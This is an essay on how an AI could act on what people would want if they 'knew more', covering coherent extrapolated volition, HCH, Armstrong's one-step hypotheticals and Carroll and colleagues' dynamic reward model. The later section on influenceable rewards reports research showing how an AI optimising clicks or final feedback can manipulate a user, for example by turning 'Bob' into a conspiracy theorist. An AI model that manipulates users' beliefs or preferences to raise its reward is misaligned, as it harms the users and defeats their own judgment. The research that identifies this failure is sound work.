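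Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an informed wish to the actual person. A wish is at a short distance if she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, as Fred would about the boxes. It is at a medium distance if she would need long education and argument first, as Elsie might before she wanted to leave the farm, and at a long distance if she would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people who want to help a friend should normally keep to short distances, because people are bad at predicting each other and too fond of interfering in other people's lives.

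### Replacing a person's beliefs

Yudkowsky describes how an AI might work out an informed wish, using the example of someone about to drink bleach. The AI builds a model that accurately predicts her decisions. It then separates her basic values from her beliefs about the world, replaces her beliefs with its own, and runs the model again.

In the simplest case, the model chooses the action a with the highest expected value,

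V(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o),

where p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if she does a, and u(o) is how much she values that outcome. The AI replaces p and leaves u alone.

Suppose a drink of water is worth 10 to her, staying thirsty is worth 0 and being poisoned is worth −1,000. She is 99.9 percent sure that the glass contains water and thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that it contains poison. By her probabilities, drinking is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, so the model correctly predicts that she will drink. The AI is 99.9 percent sure that the glass contains bleach. If its probabilities replace hers, drinking is worth 0.001 × 10 − 0.999 × 1,000 = −998.99, and the model predicts that she would leave the glass alone. If the AI also knows that the kitchen tap works, the model predicts that she would go to the tap, because she still wants water.

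People do something similar for each other. In an example from Arbital, a friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if he knew there was no orange juice.

Replacing someone's beliefs is different from telling him the facts. A commenter on the blog post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* imagines an AI telling a Christian fundamentalist that God does not exist, and the fundamentalist shouting back that the AI is wrong. The commenter suggests that the AI should instead model him as sharing its expectations about what would follow from each action he might take. This avoids the problem that Shemmer's bigot raised, because it no longer matters whether the person would believe what he was told.

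However, the method corrects only what a person expects to happen. Piper's twenty-year-old smoker already knows that she will be terrified of lung cancer at sixty, but sixty is too far away to worry her now. Replacing her beliefs with the AI's would leave this one unchanged, and the model of her would probably still smoke.

In a question-and-answer section, Yudkowsky describes extrapolation differently. The AI would estimate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, let her think for a year, and then looked at her opinions after fifty years of growing up. A smoker who had spent a year thinking about cancer might well want to stop. The two methods agree about the bleach but can disagree about smoking, and "knew more" could refer to either.

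### Beliefs that are part of a person's values

An AI can replace a person's beliefs only if it can tell them apart from her values. Loynd (2007), in an online comment, objects that most human goals contain beliefs. If we keep removing these beliefs, he argues, only the biological drives we share with animals will remain. We would also lose most of what we value in each other. When someone dies, an identical twin with the same drives is no consolation, because we miss that person's memories, hopes and convictions, including the mistaken ones.

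Suppose a monk gets up at five every morning to pray, and the AI concludes that there is no God. If the monk prays only to please God, the AI's model of him will predict that he would stop praying if he learned this. If he values prayer for its own sake, it will predict that he would continue. If he values having a purpose in life, it will predict that he might look for a different one.

The AI can't choose between these models by checking their predictions of the monk's behaviour, because they all predict that he will be in the chapel at five. It might learn more by examining his brain, which Yudkowsky allows for. But the monk may never have separated his love of God from his love of prayer, in which case his brain may contain no such division.

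One participant in the discussion of Loynd's comment says that CEV works for a person to the extent that her beliefs and desires can be separated. He doubts that much would be left of a man whose whole identity was bound up with a delusion. Another participant is sure that some of his own values don't depend on his beliefs, but allows that others might.

This seems a more reasonable position than Loynd's. The AI would replace the monk's beliefs rather than just remove them, and most of his beliefs about his friends in the monastery are presumably true, so the model would still know who they are and could still care about them. But Loynd is right that the AI needs some way to separate beliefs from values, and it may not have one for the monk's most important concern. Yudkowsky accepts that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that extracting values from it would not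 be simple. Arbital describes even "know more" as complicated and value-laden, one of its reasons for not making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI.

Even a perfect separation would cause a problem when knowledge changes what a person values. Ruth, the obtuse young woman who lectures her friends about their faults, might become kinder if she fully understood how much she hurt them. The formula can't represent this change because u stays the same whatever she learns. The modeled Ruth would predict her friends' tears more accurately but give them as little weight as Ruth does now. An AI could avoid this result by letting the new knowledge change her values, but it would then have to decide which changes counted as knowing more and which were merely effects of the process.

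### Estimating what is good for someone

Some defenders of CEV argue that it can tolerate errors that would refute a full-information account, because it uses the informed self only to help an AI find out what people value. The answer has to be accurate enough for the AI to decide what to do next, but it does not have to define what is good for people in every case. Yudkowsky also intended CEV only as a starting point, which people's informed wishes could replace with something better, so its programmers would not have to get everything right the first time.

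This argument works best against Sobel's worry that an advisor who recovers her memories of many lives may misjudge some of them, since her mistakes would make the AI's estimate only slightly less accurate. It also helps with Sobel's objection that recovering the memories might drive her insane, because an AI that needs only an estimate can avoid the amnesia model, for example by consulting a parliament of selves who have each lived one life.

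The "too many voices" objection is weaker against coherent extrapolated volition but still applies. When two informed selves disagree, a theorist who wants a definition has to say which is right or accept that there is no answer, whereas the AI can record the disagreement and act on neither wish. Yudkowsky planned for this by having the AI predict a range of possible wishes and leave people's options open where the range is wide. He has since said that the only limit on the number of voices is how many the available computers can model. But more computing power would not settle a disagreement between a woman's self at twenty, who wants to travel, and her self at sixty, who wishes she had stayed near her sister.

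The epistemic argument is a weak answer to the "better off dead" objection. Suppose nine informed selves each have a one in five chance of misjudging whether an ordinary life is worth living. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 2 percent of the time. But if they have all become used to a nearly perfect existence, they may all make the same mistake, and then the majority will be wrong 20 percent of the time. The AI also could not correct the mistake after acting on it, because the person would be dead.

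A reader commenting on the Arbital article suggests giving the informed self only the knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources. Such a self would see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless. This limit would help if the informed self was comparing an ordinary life with one that nobody could reach, but not if knowledge within the person's reach was enough to make her despise her present life.

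Yudkowsky also considered making the AI more cautious about distant wishes. He imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on this basis, though it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. A recommendation to kill someone would have to meet the stricter standard for positive action. But by the time he finished the essay, he was no longer sure that the first version of CEV should include these rules.

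It is also unclear what the informed self's wishes are evidence of. Arbital combines CEV with a theory of what "right" means. On this theory, asking what is right means asking what an ideal version of ourselves would want, one that had all the facts, had weighed every argument, and had full self-knowledge and self-control. This makes the informed self's wishes constitutive of what is right, though the theory concerns what is right in general and not just one person's good.

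The AI would then be estimating what this ideal self would want, and small errors would not matter much. But Sobel and Rosati's objections would apply to the ideal self. If no such self could exist, or if several possible selves fitted the description and wanted different things, the AI would have nothing definite to estimate.

A defender could reject that theory and say that something else makes things good for people, and that informed people are more likely to notice it. She would then have to explain why informed wishes are good evidence of what is good for people. She could say that better information usually improves people's choices, as it does for Lonnie and for the woman with the bleach. This is a good reason to trust informed wishes when someone is wrong about how to get what she wants, but a weaker one when the information would change what she wants.

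### Judging a life from a model of it

Yudkowsky replies more directly to Sobel's claim that an advisor must live some lives to judge them. In CEV, the judge would examine models of the lives a person might lead. It would not have to live any of them or forget one before considering the next, so the memory of a first kiss in one life could not spoil the first kiss in another.

This resembles Sobel's report model, but with much better reports. Sobel would presumably say that even the best report leaves out what a life is like. Yudkowsky's heroin example suggests in reply that living a life does not always make someone the best judge of it. A model can include how strongly an addict would want the drug without treating that desire as a reason to supply it.

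Suppose Yudkowsky would rate his life at 90 if he were a heroin addict, while his present self, knowing this, would rate that life at −60. If each possible self judged its own life, and we did not exclude the addict's attitude as irrational, the addict's life would score 90. Yudkowsky's judge would score it at −60. The judge knows the addict's rating, but Yudkowsky's present values determine how much weight it gets.

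The example is a good objection to the idea that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it, but it doesn't show that a model would capture everything a person learns by living it. Yudkowsky also wants the models to be abstract, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. He had already acknowledged in 2004 that this restriction could limit how accurately the AI predicts individuals, and could even bias its predictions.

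Rosati would ask whose standpoint the judge takes when it examines these models. A man may not want children even though he would love a child intensely if he had one. He may now regard that love much as Yudkowsky regards the addict's craving, as a strong desire he would rather not acquire. Most people would say that the love is evidence about whether parenthood would be good for him, and that the craving is much weaker evidence about whether heroin would be good for the addict. But the man, judging by his present values, may not draw this distinction.

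Yudkowsky thinks extrapolation has to start from the person as she is now. We can ask what she would mean by wisdom if she knew more, and then let that better-informed self take the next step. We can't start by asking what she would mean by it if she were wiser, because we haven't yet said what would make her wiser. He also wants the AI to ask, before it works out what she wants overall, which of her desires she would want it to consider. An addict who hates his craving could therefore exclude it, but one who is happy with it might not, even though heroin is probably no better for him.

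Another commenter on *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* proposes that the AI could identify a desire like the addict's by checking whether an earlier version of the person would have wanted to be rid of it, and whether a version without it would be glad it was gone. The commenter admits that there is no sharp line between heroin and sex. The tests may also misclassify a parent's love. A father would be horrified at the thought of losing his love for his daughter, but a version of him who had already lost it might be glad because he had more free time.

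### Idealizing, extrapolating and the order of learning

An idealized self is a version of a person with certain perfections, such as knowing every logical truth or thinking infinitely fast, however she came to have them. An extrapolated self is what the person would become after certain changes or experiences, and she need not be perfect. Lonnie-Plus is an idealized self because Railton simply gives him full information. The hunter-gatherer Fred after years of education is an extrapolated self.

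CEV uses extrapolation, but replacing all of a person's beliefs at once is closer to idealizing her. Yudkowsky has doubted that either method, defined this way, would be enough to get coherent advice from a messy human mind. Replacing beliefs requires the AI to separate them from her values. Modelling a long education doesn't, but its result may depend on what the person learns first.

For an ideal reasoner, the order of learning should make no difference to belief. If E and F are two pieces of evidence, the probability of a hypothesis H given both is the same whichever comes first:

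P(H | E and F) = P(H | F and E).

If Elsie's final estimate of wages in the city depended on which newspaper she read first, she would have made a mistake that the AI could correct.

But even without any such mistake, the order could affect what she comes to care about. Suppose she learns that a choir in the city would welcome her and that her aunt died alone in that city. If she hears about the choir first, she may spend weeks imagining herself in it and become attached to the idea. When she then learns about her aunt, she may still want to leave, but resolve to keep in touch with her friends. If she hears about her aunt first, she may come to value the farm as a place where nobody dies alone, and want to stay even after she hears about the choir. In both cases Elsie ends up believing the same things, and she hasn't reasoned badly in either.

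Ten facts can be learned in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, and a real education contains many more facts. The AI might also improve her empathy before her reasoning, or the other way round, and this could affect how she interpreted everything she learned afterwards. It could model a sample of these paths and act only on wishes she held at the end of nearly all of them, but on many questions there might be few such wishes.

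Yudkowsky expects more knowledge to bring people closer together when they disagree about facts, but *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* warns that extrapolation could drive them further apart. A Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours much the same way but have completely different plans for the universe, and those plans matter more as we imagine the two having more power and knowledge. The post therefore suggests first finding out what humanity agrees on, and then extrapolating. So the order of the AI's steps may matter too. Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second order if the first produced no agreement, and have it give up if the second also failed.

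Arbital considers a similar problem with pizza. Someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could work out what she would ask for if she learned that her preferences were circular. If her answer depended heavily on how the AI explained this to her, it could do something simpler, such as letting her choose the toppings and making sure none were poisonous.

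The same approach would limit what CEV could do for Elsie. Presumably every educated version of Fred would reject an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, whatever he learned first. Yudkowsky thought CEV might need only broad agreements of this kind, since he wanted it to give humanity emergency help and leave people to make their own decisions. If Elsie's informed wishes about the farm depended on whether she heard about the choir or her aunt first, the AI would have to leave that decision to her.

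## Other ways to give an AI's hypothetical humans knowledge

Marta has always lived in a mountain valley with no road, and she wants it to stay isolated, partly because lowlanders carry a fever that she thinks nothing can prevent. But a vaccine has existed for forty years. For an AI to act on what Marta would want if she "knew more", as in coherent extrapolated volition, its designers have to decide what the hypothetical Marta learns, in what form, and whose answer the AI should accept. Several proposals try to answer these questions without relying on a single Marta who knows everything.

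### Many copies who each see a part

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Paul Christiano proposes dividing a question among many copies of a person. He imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". He considered it his best precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", although it had plenty of problems. Pace's wiki article of the same name connects the idea with iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems by having people answer questions with the AI's help.

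If Marta used such a machine, she might split the question about the valley into three: who would leave, what wool would sell for, and what would happen to the harvest procession. Each copy who received one of these questions could split it into three more. With ten levels of copies below the original Marta, there would be 88,573 Martas. Each would read only one question and at most three answers, and the original would make the final judgment.

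This avoids Sobel's objection that one mind could not hold all the information. It also largely avoids Rosati's objection, because every copy has Marta's present character and concerns.

But HCH adds thinking time without adding facts. The copies start with Marta's beliefs, so all 88,573 of them think that nothing can prevent the fever. The designers could give them a library or let them question a doctor, but would then have to choose the sources. The copies also can't supply acquaintance with city life, because none of them has lived in a city. The original Marta would get only a summary of summaries about it, which is a weaker version of Sobel's report model.

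The definition also has a technical gap. If M(Q) is the machine's answer to a question Q, and H(Q, M) is what Marta would answer with the machine's help, then HCH requires that

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every Q.

A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, pointed out that many machines probably satisfy this condition and that some of them might be weird. For example, if Marta would simply pass the question about the road to the machine and repeat its reply, a machine that always replied "build it" and one that always replied "don't build it" would both satisfy the condition. We can remove the ambiguity by having the lowest level of copies answer without a machine, but then the answer may depend on how many levels there are.

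No actual AI could imitate Marta perfectly, so Christiano also described versions in which an algorithm predicts what she would say. He hoped that these would be as capable as the algorithm and still follow the person's judgment, at least if she was prudent and wise. He saw a tension between these aims, because a Marta who refuses to read strange or very persuasive answers is harder to mislead but also learns less.

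### One small change at a time

Stuart Armstrong's proposal stays closer to the actual person. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a hypothetical is a short event, such as an email or a question from a friend, that makes someone think about a subject and judge it. The AI estimates how she would respond to each of a vast number of such events over, say, a week. It treats each event as the first of the week because a long series might change her values, and the AI would then be shaping them instead of finding out what they were.

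Armstrong described this as a tentative first step of coherent extrapolated volition. He wanted to know what people would think when they met a new problem, not what they would think if they were smarter. One of his examples is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them.

Armstrong represents each judgment by a number, J(A, B), which is positive if the person thinks A better than B and larger if she feels more strongly. Suppose a friend asks Marta whether she would want a doctor to be able to reach her grandson within an hour if he broke his leg. She then favours the road with a strength of 4. If the friend had instead asked whether she wanted strangers driving up to watch the harvest procession, she would have opposed it with a strength of 6. He expects such answers to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday questions do,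 but he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative.

The AI still has to combine the answers. Adding these two gives 4 − 6 = −2, so Marta is against the road. But if the AI also estimated her replies to two rewordings of the question about the doctor, and got the same answer to both, the total would be 12 − 6 = 6 and she would be for it. The result changes even though Marta's views don't, because the AI has counted her answer about the doctor three times. This is much like Velleman's problem that one fact can be pictured accurately in many ways, and vividness doesn't solve it here either.

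So whoever chooses the method of combining the answers has much of the control over the result. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that Armstrong's later research agenda leaves most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI, while people build in the definitions, the assumptions and the process of synthesis. Marta supplies the judgments, but she does not decide how to combine them unless the designers also ask her about that.

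Armstrong's method handles the fever well, because a single email could tell Marta about the vaccine. It also puts very little strain on her mind and barely changes her standpoint. But a week of imaginary emails, each imagined as the first she receives, can't teach her what living in a city would be like. The method therefore has the same weakness as the limited-information accounts that could not explain what was wrong with Elsie's life on the farm.

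### When the AI changes the person

If Marta used an AI every day for years, its answers would keep affecting what she believed and wanted, whether or not anyone intended this. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong warned that an agent that learns its values from people can have a motive to manipulate what it learns, and he gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that would not do this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues developed a general model for such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

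They adapted the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps and receives a reward for each. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which include her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences;
- A, the actions open to the AI;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′;
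- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person, in cognitive state θ, would give to that step.

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, but here every version of the person can score every step, including steps that happen while she is in a different cognitive state. If no course of action is best according to every version, somebody has to choose whose scores count.

In the paper's main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob starts in his natural state, where he gives doing nothing a score of 10 and being shown conspiracy theories a score of −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives them −100 and 100. The table gives the totals over three steps for the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

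| Objective | Whose scores count | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the AI | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, if the AI leaves his development unchanged | 30 | Ruled out |
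| Myopic reward | Bob now, about the next step only | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has picked as correct | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob, each with a veto over anything worse than inaction | Allowed | Ruled out |

Under real-time reward, the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist because doing so scores −100 at the first step but 100 at each of the other two. The researchers compare this objective with recommender systems that learn from clicks, and final reward with the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it.

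Most of the other objectives leave Bob alone, but they have their own faults. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the initial-reward objective would have kept him one. The paper also describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI decides whether to nudge her to exercise. The tired Diana rates a nudge at −100, and the energised Diana who would result from it rates it at 100. Many people would want the AI to protect Bob and nudge Diana, but all her numbers are the same as his, so a rule that uses only the structure of the model must treat them the same way.

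The ideal advisor belongs under privileged reward, where Carroll and colleagues also put coherent extrapolated volition. They see nothing wrong with this objective if someone has picked a self whose scores lead to good results. But they doubt that anyone could put a person in the state of an ideal observer, whom the philosopher Roderick Firth described as omniscient. They also mention a more modest option, in which the AI scores each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. This would be enough to correct for Marta's mistake about the vaccine.

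An AI could serve the right self and still leave the person unhappy with the result. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If an AI always serves his ambitious self, it pushes him into writing poetry, which he then hates. An AI that served an informed Marta might likewise leave the actual Marta in a life she disliked.

ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. The AI may do something only if every self thinks it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it must choose one for which no alternative is better for some self without being worse for another. The AI can still make quite large changes. For example, a person stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher may have selves who disagree about the careers but agree that either is better than staying stuck. Adding an ideal advisor to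 the selves would give the advisor a veto, but no power to overrule the others. In many cases, including Bob's, doing nothing is the only permitted policy.

### Correcting beliefs within limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend this work by tracking a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. They treat some changes in her preferences as natural and ask which changes an AI may cause. The AI may try to improve her well-being only within five constraints. It should not set her wants against her values, and she should endorse the outcome when she looks back. It should limit how far and how fast it shifts her preferences, and it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

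The constraint on factual beliefs, "epistemic integrity", comes closest to "knew more". If ℰ(b) measures the error in a belief b that influences her preferences, then the AI's actions must satisfy

E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ),

so that the expected error never grows from one step to the next. This covers factual errors but not moral disagreements. The AI could meet it by never mentioning the vaccine, since Marta's error would then stay the same. Kanwal and Tran add that an AI may also help to reduce errors when it has reliable evidence.

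Telling Marta about the vaccine could conflict with the limit on how fast her preferences change, because she might drop her opposition to visitors overnight. The proposal has some room to avoid this because it measures the AI's influence against a baseline. That baseline could be how she would have changed if the AI had done very little or, in education, if she had had a human tutor. If the baseline included a good doctor visiting the valley, the news about the vaccine would hardly count as influence. But choosing that baseline already assumes that Marta ought to know what a doctor would have told her.

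*Constructive Alignment* reports no experiment of its own but cites its authors' earlier finding that students' preferences about education can depend on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting these theories changes the preferences. This supports the assumption that correcting people's factual beliefs can change what they want, but not the claim that their corrected wants show what is good for them.

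Other recent work examines which changes in a person's preferences an AI should follow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant treats a user's values as fixed when it takes her currently inferred preferences as its target. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences from those an AI might ignore. If her answers drifted because she had stopped considering all the information in front of her, the AI might do better to rely on her earlier ones, but if she was still forming a view, her later answers are the better guide. The answers may look the same in both cases, so the AI needs to know why they changed.

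Training on human feedback does not usually record such reasons. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), it treats all feedback the same way, whether the feedback expresses a deep moral commitment or a superficial preference. If Marta rejected a plan for the road, the training would treat her rejection the same whether she was defending her way of life or had slept badly.

### Predicting what an informed person would say

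Even if an informed Marta's wishes should count, the AI still has to find out what they are. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the normative problem of choosing a target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and the dynamic problem that arises when the target changes. One tempting answer to the epistemic problem is to ask a language model what Marta would say if she were informed.

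The training that makes language models helpful may make them worse at predicting people's choices. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared models before and after training on human preferences. In strategic games with several rounds, the "base" models, which lacked this training, predicted people's choices better than the trained models by nearly 10 to 1. The trained models did better on all 12 types of one-shot textbook game, on choices between lotteries, and in the first round of the longer games. The researchers conclude that the training makes models expect people to behave as a normative theory recommends. This expectation helps when people do behave that way, but people who have played several rounds together also retaliate and return favours.

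The response people prefer from an AI may not be the one they would give themselves. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that training a model more strongly on people's preferences made it assign lower probability to responses people had written, whichever direction the preferences pushed it in.

Both results concern people as they are, and it is unclear how they apply to an informed person. Someone who knew more might behave more as normative theories recommend, and then the trained models' bias would do less harm. But the bias could also lead a model to predict that Marta would want whatever its trainers would approve of, for example that any informed woman would welcome a road. A tree of predicted copies, as in HCH, would give such errors more chances to occur. If a model had a 1% chance of mispredicting each copy of Marta, independently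 of the others, a tree of 40 copies would contain at least one wrong answer about a third of the time.

Researchers could check some of these predictions. A model could predict what people like Marta would say about the road after learning of the vaccine, and researchers could then tell such people about the vaccine and ask them about the road. Researchers could not check a prediction about a Marta who had lived two whole lives, because nobody can produce such a person to ask.

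### Four informed Martas

The table compares four ways to inform Marta before asking her whether her valley should stay isolated. Her answers are invented to illustrate how the choice of method could affect the result.

| What she gets | Who has the last word | Illustrative answer | Objection it avoids | Objection it faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections to her false beliefs | Marta, otherwise unchanged | Let a doctor visit, but build no road | One mind can't hold it all; the advisor has a different standpoint | It ignores lives she has never thought of |
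| Every fact the AI has, as true propositions | A Marta who knows all those facts | Stay isolated | Living one life spoils the experience of the next | Facts may not tell her what a life is like |
| A life in the valley and a life in a city, as memories | A Marta who remembers both | Build the road | Some lives can be judged only by living them | Her memories may be distorted and her standpoint may have changed |
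| One of those lives each, for two separate Martas | Whoever chooses the rule for combining their answers | The valley Marta says no and the city Marta says yes | One mind can't hold it all | Too many voices |

Correcting Marta's beliefs removes her fear of the fever but not her dislike of strangers, so she would let in a doctor but not the tourists. Like Elsie, she learns nothing about lives she has never thought of.

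The Marta who has all the AI's facts may learn that most valleys like hers lost their young people within a generation of getting a road, and how many of those people were glad they had left. But if the experience requirement is true, she doesn't fully understand what they were glad about. And like the advisor who reads a report on the isolated village, she has to judge a life lived without the knowledge she now has.

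If the Marta who remembers both lives had lived in the valley second, she might remember the city mainly as noise and so want to keep the road out of the valley. Amnesia between the lives would make their order matter less, but she would still need a standpoint from which to compare them, as with the villager and the journalist.

The two Martas each understand one life well. If the AI may act only when both agree, it will not build the road, and the valley will stay isolated, as the valley Marta wanted. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that cautious rules risk favouring inaction in this way. Doing nothing looks neutral in Bob's case because the AI would be the one introducing the conspiracy theories, but in Marta's case it settles the question she was asked. It also decides the matter for her neighbours, some of whom might want to leave.

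The AI could still look for smaller steps that both Martas support. Both would presumably want the valley's children to have the vaccine, and the AI could arrange for a doctor to bring it on foot.
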